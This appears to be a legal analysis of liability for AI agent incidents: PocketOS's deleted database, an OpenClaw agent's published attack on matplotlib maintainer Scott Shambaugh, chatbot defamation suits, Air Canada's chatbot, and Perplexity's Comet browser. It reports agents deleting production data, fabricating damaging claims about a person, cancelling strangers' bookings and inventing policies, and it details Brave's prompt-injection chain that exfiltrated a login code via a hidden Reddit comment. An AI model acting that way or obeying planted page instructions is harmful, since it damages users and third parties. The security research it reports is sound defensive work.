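Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers. Suppose PocketOS had not recovered the data and its customers, the rental firms, had lost a total of $150,000. They would claim against PocketOS first, because their contracts were with PocketOS. PocketOS could not safely argue that the agent acted by itself, because California has abolished that defence by statute. The terms of its contracts might still limit what it owed.

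PocketOS would then try to recover the money from Railway and from Anysphere, the company that made Cursor. PocketOS probably had no contract with Anthropic, because Cursor normally buys access to Claude and resells it. Mallett's article wrongly describes Anthropic as Cursor's operator. The mistake matters because a company can generally bring a contract claim only against another party to the contract.

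To sue, PocketOS would need to identify a broken promise. A promise about what a product is or does is called a warranty, and suppliers of business software usually disclaim nearly all warranties and offer the product "as is". Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which says its guardrails "can stop" commands that would destroy a production environment, and he could argue that this was a warranty. Anysphere could answer that "can stop" doesn't promise that the guardrails will stop them. It could also point to an entire-agreement clause, a common term under which only the contract counts, not the marketing. A customer who relied on a false statement may still have a claim for misrepresentation.

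Even a successful claim might recover very little. Standard terms commonly cap the supplier's total liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year, and rule out compensation for lost profits and lost data. If PocketOS paid Cursor $200 a month and Railway $500, such caps would limit it to $2,400 from Cursor and $6,000 from Railway, leaving at least $141,600 of its losses uncovered.

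Courts sometimes refuse to apply a liability cap. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), an alarm company had ignored fire signals from a New York skyscraper because its dispatcher had misunderstood a phone call. New York's highest court held that the company could not rely on its cap if a jury found it grossly negligent. PocketOS could argue that Railway knew how dangerous instant deletion was, because it had already added a delay to deletions on its website. Railway would say that it had documented the command and that other customers depended on it. Gross negligence requires something close to recklessness, and keeping an old interface that worked as documented probably falls short of that.

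English law gives more protection to customers who had to accept a supplier's standard terms, because a liability cap in those terms must be reasonable. In *St Albans v. ICL* (1996), a software error led a council to set its local tax too low, which cost it about £1.3 million. The courts struck down the supplier's £100,000 cap, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance.

Any court would also look at what PocketOS did. It kept a powerful token in an ordinary file, relied on its host for recent backups and apparently let the agent run commands without approving each one.

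AI suppliers' indemnities would not help, since they mostly cover copyright claims. Cloud hosts' terms often require the customer to pay if its use of the service leads someone else to sue the host. So if a rental firm sued Railway, Railway might be able to recover the cost from PocketOS. A large company can negotiate higher liability caps and firm promises about backups, but a small one usually has to accept the standard terms. Most of the loss would therefore fall on PocketOS and the rental firms.

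### Why the EU's product liability law does not help

The EU's new Product Liability Directive overrides contract terms that limit a maker's liability, but only for claims by individuals. Products already on the market when it takes effect remain under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. An older agent would come under the new rules if an update substantially changed it.

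Besides the loss of private data, the directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health. It also covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes. An insurer that has paid an individual can take over that person's claim.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. In judging this, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for that behaviour. An agent's maker would therefore find it hard to argue that nobody could have predicted a particular deletion.

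The directive also helps claimants prove their case, which is hard for anyone outside the companies involved. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant material, such as an agent's logs. If a defect or its link to the damage is likely but still too technically difficult for the claimant to prove, the court can presume it. The claimant can sue the maker of the product or of a defective component, so someone harmed by an agent might be able to sue both the company that built it and the company that trained the model. If the maker is outside the EU, the claimant can sue the importer.

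PocketOS could not claim under the directive, because it is a company and its data was professional. A self-employed person with three rental cars is an individual, but she could not claim for her booking records because they are professional data too. A holidaymaker who found no car waiting would have lost only time and money, and the directive covers financial loss only when it results from injury, damaged property or lost data.

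The rule is stricter for data than for other property, so a file used for both work and private life is not covered, even though a laptop used for both is. According to the preamble, professional data is excluded to prevent an excessive number of lawsuits.

### What insurance covers

Most American businesses have general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone or damage someone else's property. Since January 2026 insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to these policies. Verisk, whose wording much of the industry uses, wrote three of them. One removes cover for injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for that category, and the third is for separate policies that cover a company's products and finished work. Each insurer chooses whether to use them. The exclusions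 define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content such as text, images or code. An agent that writes its own commands almost certainly fits that definition.

The new exclusions would have made little difference to PocketOS, because standard general liability policies have long excluded lost data, which is not tangible property under their terms. The exclusions matter more when an agent causes physical damage, for example by turning off a building's heating so that the pipes freeze and flood a tenant's stock.

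Cyber insurance is more relevant, because it can pay for the policyholder's own losses, including the cost of restoring data and the income lost during an outage. Many cyber policies don't mention AI, so whether they pay depends on definitions written with hackers in mind. Some policies pay only after a security failure, such as unauthorised access. PocketOS could argue that nobody had authorised the agent to use that token. The insurer could answer that PocketOS itself had put the agent to work among those files, and that nobody had broken in. Broader policies also cover system failures, usually meaning unplanned outages that no attacker caused, including those due to staff mistakes. An agent's mistake seems to fit that description, though an insurer might object that the agent issued the command deliberately.

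Policies that cover lost income typically start paying only after a waiting period, often eight to twelve hours. Crane had his old backup running within about 30 hours, so with a twelve-hour wait PocketOS could claim for about 18 hours at most. The rental firms may have bought their own cover for outages at a supplier.

To cover the rental firms' claims against it, PocketOS would need professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in a company's services. Some insurers are withdrawing from AI risks in this area too. W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that applies to any use of AI. A policy with that exclusion could cover very little of the work of a software company whose programmers all use coding agents. Other insurers have started to cover AI risks. Coalition added AI-related security failures to its cyber policies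 in 2024, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to sell cover, developed by the start-up Armilla, for losses caused when a company's AI tools perform badly.

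## The matplotlib case: an agent that published an attack on a named person

In February 2026 an AI agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had turned down its code. A damaged reputation is harder to restore than the data PocketOS lost, which it got back within days. As at PocketOS, nothing suggests that an outsider hijacked the agent, but it is less clear whether the person who ran it wanted the attack.

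### An agent with its own website

The agent ran on OpenClaw, the program that the unauthorised Cline release installed later that month. OpenClaw is free software that connects a language model to messaging apps and to tools on the user's computer. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* explains that the user gives the software a goal, and it breaks the goal into steps, installs the tools it needs and tries to get around obstacles. The developer Peter Steinberger started the project in November 2025, and it became popular in early 2026. *Agents Unleashed* reports millions of installations within days, while Shambaugh said it was running on hundreds of thousands of computers. Many people left their agents running for days without checking on them.

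Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. It is downloaded about 130 million times a month, according to his first account of the case, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Coding agents had been sending the project so much poor code that it now required each contribution to involve a human who understood it. An account called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement. Shambaugh saw that the account belonged to an agent and closed the request. He had reserved the task for beginners, and he later explained that describing it for them had taken him longer than doing it himself would have.

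The agent replied with a link to an article of about 1,100 words on its own website, with Shambaugh's name in the title. The article attributed his decision to prejudice, insecurity and fear that AI would replace him. The agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and the web for personal information about him. Shambaugh says it also presented invented details as fact. It later posted an apology, but the article stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

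### What the operator had told it

About a week later, the person who ran the agent published an anonymous statement, which Shambaugh quotes in his fourth post on The Shamblog. The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent worked in a sandboxed virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the operator's personal data. The sandbox didn't protect Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish to the web from inside it.

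The agent worked mainly through GitHub's command-line program, which let it copy projects, submit code, post comments and update its website. The operator told it to set itself timed reminders to look for work and check for replies, and to blog often. The operator also switched the agent between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The AI Incident Database lists the model involved as unknown.

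OpenClaw keeps an agent's standing instructions in a file called SOUL.md. This agent's file called it a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, support free speech and not back down when it was right. The file also told it not to be an "asshole" or leak private information. None of this resembles the elaborate prompts people use to jailbreak a model. The rule against bad behaviour was only more text in the model's context, like the rules at PocketOS.

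The operator may not have written all of these instructions. The default SOUL.md includes an invitation for the agent to edit the file as it learns, and the operator could not say when the line about not backing down had appeared. The operator admitted to supervising the agent very little. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. After it reported the angry reaction to the article, the operator told it to act more professionally.

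### Who decided to attack him

Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without the operator's direction. He estimates a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved the article, and a 5 percent chance that a human wrote it or had a chatbot write it in an ordinary chat.

The best evidence that a program was at work is the account's activity record, which Shambaugh published on The Shamblog. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the article appeared eight hours into that stretch. A person could hardly have done this by hand. But the public record covers only what the agent did on GitHub, not the messages it received, so it would look the same if the operator had sent a one-line instruction at any time.

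The operator denies having ordered the attack or read the article before it appeared. One sentence in the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but the sentences around it suggest the operator left out a "not". The SOUL.md file in the statement matches one the agent had posted, apart from a few missing lines at the end, but the operator controlled both the agent and its website. No independent party has verified the file, the statement or the operator's identity. The operator left the agent running for six days after the article appeared and has not explained why.

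The agent could plausibly have acted alone. In August 2026 Willison quoted another OpenClaw agent, which had found that an Australian gym's booking site let it cancel other people's reservations. It tested this on the person at the top of a waiting list, and the cancellation moved its user up a place. The quotation does not show what the user had asked for.

Shambaugh argues that whether the operator directed the attack matters less than people think, because either an agent attacked someone on its own or one person can now use agents to harass thousands with little effort. That is a reasonable view of the danger, but the operator's role could decide the outcome of a lawsuit.

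### What a defamation claim would require

Defamation is the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Adams (2026), a Delaware judge, lists five elements under that state's law in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. The statement must be defamatory, it must reach a third party, it must be about the claimant, the third party must understand its defamatory meaning, and it must cause injury. Many US states presume injury for some especially serious accusations, such as accusing someone of a crime.

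Much of the article about Shambaugh was opinion. US courts generally protect opinions unless they imply false facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990). Calling him "insecure" and "prejudiced" would probably not be enough to support a defamation claim. Shambaugh would have to rely on the invented details and show that they were false and damaging.

He would also have to prove fault. A private person usually has to show only negligence, but a public figure must show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Shambaugh would have a good argument that he was a private person. He was little known outside his field before the article, and the Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that people accused of defamation cannot create a defence by making their target famous.

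If the operator ordered the article knowing that parts were untrue, even actual malice would be easy to show. If the agent acted alone, actual malice would be very hard to show, because courts ask whether the publisher seriously doubted the statement, and this operator had not read it. The question would then be whether the operator was negligent. The operator gave an agent the power to publish, told it to respond without asking and let it run for days. Holding each post as a draft until someone had read it would have taken very little effort. The operator could answer that nobody could have expected an attack, since even Shambaugh knew of no earlier case, but later operators will not be able to make that argument.

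The operator could also deny being the publisher. That defense seems weak because the operator had the agent set up the website and post to it. GitHub, which hosted the site, has much better protection because Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally prevents people from suing a website over material that someone else provided. It remains unsettled whether the law also protects an AI company from claims about text its own model generates.

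In the first of his posts, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Shambaugh wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible in theory, but that finding that person is impossible in practice. This is a little too pessimistic, because a claimant can sue an unnamed person and ask a court to make GitHub hand over its account records. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's highest court required such a claimant first to produce enough evidence for the claim to go to trial. But the process is slow and expensive, and the records may lead only to a disposable email address. Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's identity but chose not to publish them.

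Other countries place less weight on fault. In England, a claimant does not have to prove that the publisher was careless, but must show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. An operator there could not escape liability just because they had not read the article.

### Lawsuits over what chatbots said

Most defamation claims about AI have concerned chatbots. *Walters v. OpenAI*, apparently the first such lawsuit, began in 2023 after a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that the summary named Mark Walters, a radio host who had nothing to do with the case, as the person the complaint accused of fraud and embezzlement.

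In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. One was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes the judge as saying that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it could be wrong. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) adds that Walters had not shown that Riehl believed the summary.

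The court also found that Walters could prove neither fault nor damages. According to Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented OpenAI, he could not prove even negligence, because OpenAI led the industry in reducing such errors and took great care to warn users about them. That reasoning would help any large developer, since all chatbots make mistakes and their makers warn about them. But the ruling comes from one trial court in Georgia, and other courts do not have to follow it.

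Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has got further than many expected with his suit against Google. He lists 22 false statements that he says Google's AI tools produced between August and October 2025, including that he had sexually assaulted women and had a criminal record. Google does not claim that they are true. Unlike Walters, Starbuck had complained repeatedly, starting in December 2023, before the statements he is suing over. This could matter a great deal, because it is harder for a company to deny knowing about a particular falsehood once it has been warned about it.

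On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case. Google had argued that Starbuck's complaint did not adequately show publication, actual malice or damages. To show publication, Starbuck cited two people who had asked him about the claims, and a statement by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he could hardly rely on a system he accused of making things up. That objection is strong, but at this stage a Delaware judge must accept the complaint's factual allegations and ask only whether the claimant could conceivably win.

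It is therefore hard to predict from the ruling who will win. Google had agreed, for the purposes of its motion, to assume that AI output can be defamatory. Walters also survived a motion to dismiss, but he lost once the court looked at the evidence. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) notes that Starbuck dropped an earlier suit against Meta over a chatbot's false claim that he took part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. He and Meta had settled in August 2025.

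Other claims have also ended without a ruling on the main question. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, a man whom Bing's AI had confused with a convicted terrorist had to take his claim to private arbitration in 2024. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over a statement in an AI summary that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts after reading this, the kind of evidence of loss that Walters lacked.

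### Why a public article is different

ChatGPT gave the false summary about Walters to one person, who had asked for it, had seen the warnings and could check it. An agent that posts by itself reaches people who did not request the text and never accepted any terms of use. Publication is also much easier to prove, because anyone can read the article. Employers, journalists and other AI systems may find it years later.

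Some readers believed the article even though they knew an AI had written it. This weakens an argument the operator might make, that readers would not take the article as fact because its complaints about discrimination against AI agents showed that an AI was the author. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its article without his account or the original discussion. His count was informal, and many of those commenters may just have agreed with the agent about who should be allowed to contribute code.

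In September 2025 a court in Hamburg provisionally ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about how the campaign group Campact is funded. Grok had posted the claim publicly on the social network X, and the court treated the post as xAI's own statement. German courts can issue such an order without finding fault, so this one does not show that xAI would have had to pay damages.

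### Air Canada and its chatbot

A company's agent can also mislead the company's own customers without defaming anyone. The best-known decision on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back. The site's chatbot wrote that customers could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket, even if they had already travelled. It also linked to a page where the airline stated that it would not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought tickets for about 1,640 Canadian dollars, applied for the discount within days and eventually sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words",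 but Air Canada refused the refund and offered a $200 coupon instead.

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation. For the claim to succeed, the tribunal had to find that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that the information it gave was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless in giving it, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance had caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" wording was Rivers's, though many later articles attributed it to the airline. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible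 for everything on the site.

The airline also said that Moffatt could have found the right information by following the link. Rivers answered that customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. He also found that Air Canada had not shown that it took reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

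The chat took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The chatbot may have been much simpler than today's agents, but that makes little difference to the tribunal's reasoning, which depends on whose website the customer was using.

This tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and no appeal court appears to have adopted or rejected its reasoning. Some other decisions are consistent with it. In February 2024, for example, a court in Kiel, Germany, held a business-information service responsible when its automated software wrongly reported that a company was about to lose its registration for lack of assets. The California statute that would have kept PocketOS from blaming its agent is also consistent with the tribunal's reasoning.

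The requirement of reasonable reliance protects deployers from some claims. In December 2023 a man used direct prompt injection on a California car dealer's chatbot, telling it to agree to anything a customer said, and got it to accept an offer of one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe. He could not have claimed that the chatbot misled him. An ordinary customer who asks about a refund policy and gets a believable answer can reasonably rely on it, as Moffatt did.

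### What deployers lose when their agents embarrass them

The anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun had no public reputation to lose, but most deployers do. For example, the magazine Ars Technica covered Shambaugh's story in an article that included quotations attributed to him that an AI tool had made up. The magazine withdrew the article and admitted what had happened, and its reporter apologised. More than 1,300 comments followed, and some readers wrote that they no longer trusted the magazine. Nobody has published figures on whether it lost subscribers.

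In April 2025 an AI support agent for Cursor, the coding tool later involved at PocketOS, falsely told users that a new policy limited them to one computer each. Several users said publicly that they had cancelled their subscriptions, and one of the company's founders apologised. But by November the company was earning revenue at a rate of more than $1 billion a year, so the lasting damage was probably small.

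Alphabet's share price is the one most often cited as evidence. It fell by more than 7 percent on 8 February 2023, reducing the company's market value by about $100 billion, after people noticed a factual error in an advertisement for Bard, a Google chatbot that was not an agent. Investors were also worried that day about competition from Microsoft, which had just announced its own AI search engine, and the two causes can't be separated using one company's fall on one day.

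Better studies exist for data breaches. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms* (Kamiya et al., 2021) compared companies' share prices around the announcement of an attack with the prices expected from the wider market's movements. When attackers had taken customers' financial information, the companies lost about 1 percent of their value on average, more than the direct costs could explain. Other attacks had no significant effect. An agent that leaks bank details might cause a similar loss, but the study does not cover agents that insult people or invent policies.

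Experiments on customers' attitudes give mixed results. In *When Algorithms Fail* (2021), Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found that people blamed a brand less for a harmful error made by an algorithm than for one made by a person, because they held the algorithm less responsible. This difference disappeared when the algorithm seemed more human, for example because it had a name. The experiments mostly measured reactions to invented scenarios, not what customers later bought. There is therefore little evidence of how much deployers lose, and any figure a company puts on this risk is largely a guess.

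## Perplexity's Comet browser: hijacked by web pages, and sued by Amazon

A browser agent works in its user's accounts, whereas MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, posted from its own. It runs in the browser where the user reads email, shops and banks, so it can do nearly anything the user could do on the sites they are logged in to. In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a browser that works much like Google Chrome but has an optional agent, the Assistant, which can summarise pages, search the web and buy things. That summer, researchers showed that a stranger could take control of the Assistant through a comment on a web page. In November, Amazon sued Perplexity over the Assistant's shopping in the Amazon store.

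### From a Reddit comment to the user's email

Engineers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, examined Comet while the company was building its own browsing agent. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, published by Brave in August 2025, describes an attack that begins with a Reddit comment containing instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. Comet gave its model the text of the page, including the hidden part, without separating it from the user's request.

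In Brave's demonstration, the user opened the page and clicked the button for a summary. Without any further action from the user, the Assistant followed the instructions in the comment. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address. Because the user was already logged in, the instructions had the Assistant start a new login at a variant of Perplexity's web address, which the browser treated as a different site. Perplexity then emailed the user a one-time code. The Assistant read the code in Gmail, where the user was also logged in, and posted it with the email address as a reply to the Reddit comment. The attacker could read them there and take over the Perplexity account.

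Comet has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, as does almost any browser agent that can use its owner's accounts. The three are hard to separate in a browser, because people use it to read both strangers' pages and their own private ones, and the agent can leak data by posting it on any site with a comment box.

The attack took over only a Perplexity account, but many sites let people log in or reset a password with an emailed code, so an agent that reads email can often get into those accounts too. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib don't report how often the attack worked, and Brave had a commercial reason to publicise a rival's flaw. But Perplexity acknowledged the flaw within two days, so there is little doubt that it existed.

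### Why the barrier between websites did not help

Browser makers have been defending users against hostile pages since the 1990s. When someone logs in to a site, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each later request to show that the person is logged in. Without a barrier, code on a hostile page could request the user's Gmail inbox in the background, and the browser would attach the cookie and give the messages to the page.

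The same-origin policy prevents code on one site from reading another site's content unless the other site allows it through cross-origin resource sharing. Under this policy, each exact address is a separate site, so Brave's variant of Perplexity's address counted as a different site.

In Brave's attack, the Assistant opened Gmail as an ordinary page, just as the user might have done, and Gmail received a normal request from a logged-in browser. The model then had both the Reddit comment and the code from the email in its context, and the Assistant typed the code into Reddit. The same-origin policy still blocks a hostile script on Reddit from reading Gmail, but the attacker didn't need one. The policy doesn't stop a person from copying text from one tab to another, and the browser let the Assistant do the same. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib call the policy "effectively useless" against such an attack.

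### Repairs and further holes

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity made a first fix on 27 July, and Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. On 13 August the attack seemed to be blocked, and Brave published its findings a week later. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib later added a note saying that further testing showed Perplexity still had not fully stopped attacks of this kind.

In October 2025 Perplexity described its defences, which included software that scans pages for injections and a requirement that users confirm sensitive steps such as sending an email or making a purchase. But researchers kept finding flaws. That month Brave reported that if a user took a screenshot of an image and asked about it, Comet would follow instructions written in the image too faintly for a person to notice. Brave reported a similar flaw in another AI browser, Fellou. Willison could not tell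 from Brave's post whether either company had fixed its flaw, and wrote that he remained "deeply skeptical of the browser agents category as a whole". In March 2026 the security company Zenity showed that a calendar invitation could make Comet read files on the user's computer and send them to an attacker. Perplexity had fixed that flaw by the time Zenity published it.

The security firm Trail of Bits disclosed in February 2026 that Perplexity had hired it to test the Assistant before Comet's launch, and that it had found four prompt injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail. Hiring testers was responsible, but anyone who sued Perplexity for negligence over stolen emails would cite these findings, because they suggest that the company knew about the danger from the start.

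Chaikin and Kaul Sahib recommend four changes to browser agents. The first is to separate the user's instructions from the page's text, which no one can yet do reliably inside a model. The second is to check each proposed action against the user's request. That would catch an agent opening Gmail when it was asked to summarize a Reddit page, but if another model does the checking, an attacker may be able to fool that model too. The third is to make users confirm sensitive actions, which works as long as they read what they are approving.

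Their last recommendation, to keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing, is the most promising because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. A program that only summarises a page doesn't need access to the user's email, and without that access the hidden comment can do very little. Kaul Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI followed several of Brave's recommendations in its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas. Atlas launched with a mode in which the agent browses without the user's logins, so it can't buy anything from the user's Amazon account in that mode.

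### Amazon tells Perplexity to stop

According to Judge Milan Smith's (2026) appeals court opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. The opinion says Amazon told Perplexity again after the Assistant began shopping there.

The two companies mainly disagreed about whether the Assistant should identify itself. Browsers send sites a line of text called a user-agent string, which names the browser. Amazon wanted this line to show when the Assistant was active, so it could block the Assistant and still admit the human customer, but Perplexity declined. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon's complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity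 released a version of Comet that evaded it. Smith notes that the companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string to get around the barrier.

In a cease-and-desist letter dated 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add an item to a delivery already on its way. It also wrote that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect customers' passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them secure. Perplexity replied publicly that Comet stores login details only on the user's device, and accused Amazon of caring more about "serving you ads, sponsored results, and influencing your purchasing decisions" than about its customers' convenience (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

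Both companies had money at stake. Amazon earns a great deal from advertisements that an agent would ignore, and it launched its own AI agents in 2025. Perplexity needed access to the largest online shop in the United States to make its browser useful. Amazon's security concern was still reasonable after Brave's findings, since a hijacked agent in a shopping account can see the customer's address and order history and spend their money.

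### The March injunction

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. Congress passed its first version in 1984. The act is chiefly a criminal statute, but it also lets victims sue. For the kind of claim Amazon brought, it had to show that Perplexity

1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. did so without authorisation or beyond its authorisation,
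3. thereby obtained information
4. from a protected computer, which includes practically any computer connected to the internet, and
5. caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during a case. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The time Amazon's staff spent detecting and blocking Comet cost well over $5,000. Search Engine Land's *Court restricts Perplexity’s AI shopping bot from accessing Amazon* reports that the order also required Perplexity to delete the data it had collected.

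Chesney's reasoning followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power ran a website that gathered people's contacts from several social networks. With its users' permission, it sent their Facebook friends messages promoting Power. Facebook told Power to stop and tried to block it, but Power continued. The court held that the users' permission might have been enough at first, but not after Facebook refused. It compared Power to a man who has a friend's key to a safe-deposit box but arrives at the bank with a shotgun, and whom the bank can still throw out. Amazon had also told Perplexity to stop and tried to block it.

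Chesney had described the decision as a close call. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that she refused Perplexity's request that Amazon post a $1 billion bond to cover losses if the order proved wrong. But she delayed the order for a week so that Perplexity could go to the Ninth Circuit, which suspended the order before it took effect. Comet's users could keep shopping on Amazon throughout the appeal.

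### Who accessed Amazon's computers?

On 4 August 2026 three judges of the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to rule on AI agents under the act. The judges found that Amazon would probably fail on the first requirement, because Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers. They did not decide whether Amazon's refusal outweighed its customers' permission.

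This conclusion depends on how Comet divides the agent loop between the user's computer and Perplexity's servers. Suppose a user tells the Assistant to find a kettle on Amazon. The browser on the user's computer requests the page from Amazon. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction for the next step. The browser carries out the instruction and requests another page, and the loop repeats. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's servers.

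Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the store. Amazon answered that Safari displays pages, while the Assistant moves through the store by itself under the direction of Perplexity's servers. Perplexity itself said that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper".

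Smith began with the act's wording, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, meaning a person or an organisation. The Assistant is neither, so the question was whether Perplexity had used it as a tool to access Amazon's system. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that access means entering a computer system or part of one. The judges decided that the user enters Amazon's system with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not enter it by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

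*Power Ventures* did not settle the matter, because the court there had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had discussed only authorisation. Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were breaking the act, its customers might be guilty of helping it, and Smith thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to make using a shopping assistant a crime. The claim under California's similar statute failed for the same reason.

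Who gained entry depends on more than the route that the data takes. If a thief takes over an employee's laptop and uses it to enter her company's network, his own computer never connects to that network, but no court would call her the intruder. Comet's users differ from that employee because they asked for the visits to Amazon. Smith left room for factors other than the route by not deciding what would happen if Perplexity controlled the Assistant in a way that meant Perplexity itself gained entry.

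*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticises this reservation as vague, because a software company could cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become the party responsible. Another appeals court faced a similar question in 2008, when it held that customers of the television company Cablevision, not the company itself, made the copies when they pressed "record" on a system that ran entirely on the company's equipment. But a video recorder does only what its user selects, while an agent makes many choices its user never sees, and the comparison weakens as the company's servers make more of those choices.

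### The arguments about a wider ban

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an online civil liberties group, supported Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), joined by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and others. Smith's clearest description of how Comet works comes from this brief. EFF later said the ruling was legally and technically correct because users operate the tool. Browser makers have good reason to worry about the opposite ruling, because if a company "accesses" every site where someone uses its browser feature, any site could threaten the makers of ad blockers or password managers with a hacking claim just by telling them to stay away.

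The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, and the American Civil Liberties Union also filed a joint brief urging the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. The institute has long defended journalists and researchers who use automated tools to study online platforms, often against the platforms' wishes, and a broad reading could make some of their work a crime.

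Amazon's best argument is that a shop cannot protect its customers from agents it can't recognise. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson, who compares shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which she says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. This is a persuasive argument for requiring agents to identify themselves, but a much weaker one for showing that an agent is hacking if it doesn't.

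Amazon also had little evidence of danger to its own store. Its expert could not fully reproduce the security risks, and only one of his examples involved a shopping site, which was not Amazon. Perplexity said it had already dealt with any such risks. The judges accepted that the Assistant might introduce some risk but found the evidence too weak to support an injunction. They were also unpersuaded that Comet spoiled the shopping experience, since customers who chose to use the Assistant might not blame Amazon for its mistakes.

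### What the judges left open, and Amazon's second attempt

The ruling is narrow. Smith wrote that it covered only "access" under the hacking laws, applied to the technology as the companies had described it in this case, and did not create a new legal regime for AI agents. He did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, including tort. The judges also ruled only on the temporary injunction, so Amazon could still win at trial with better evidence.

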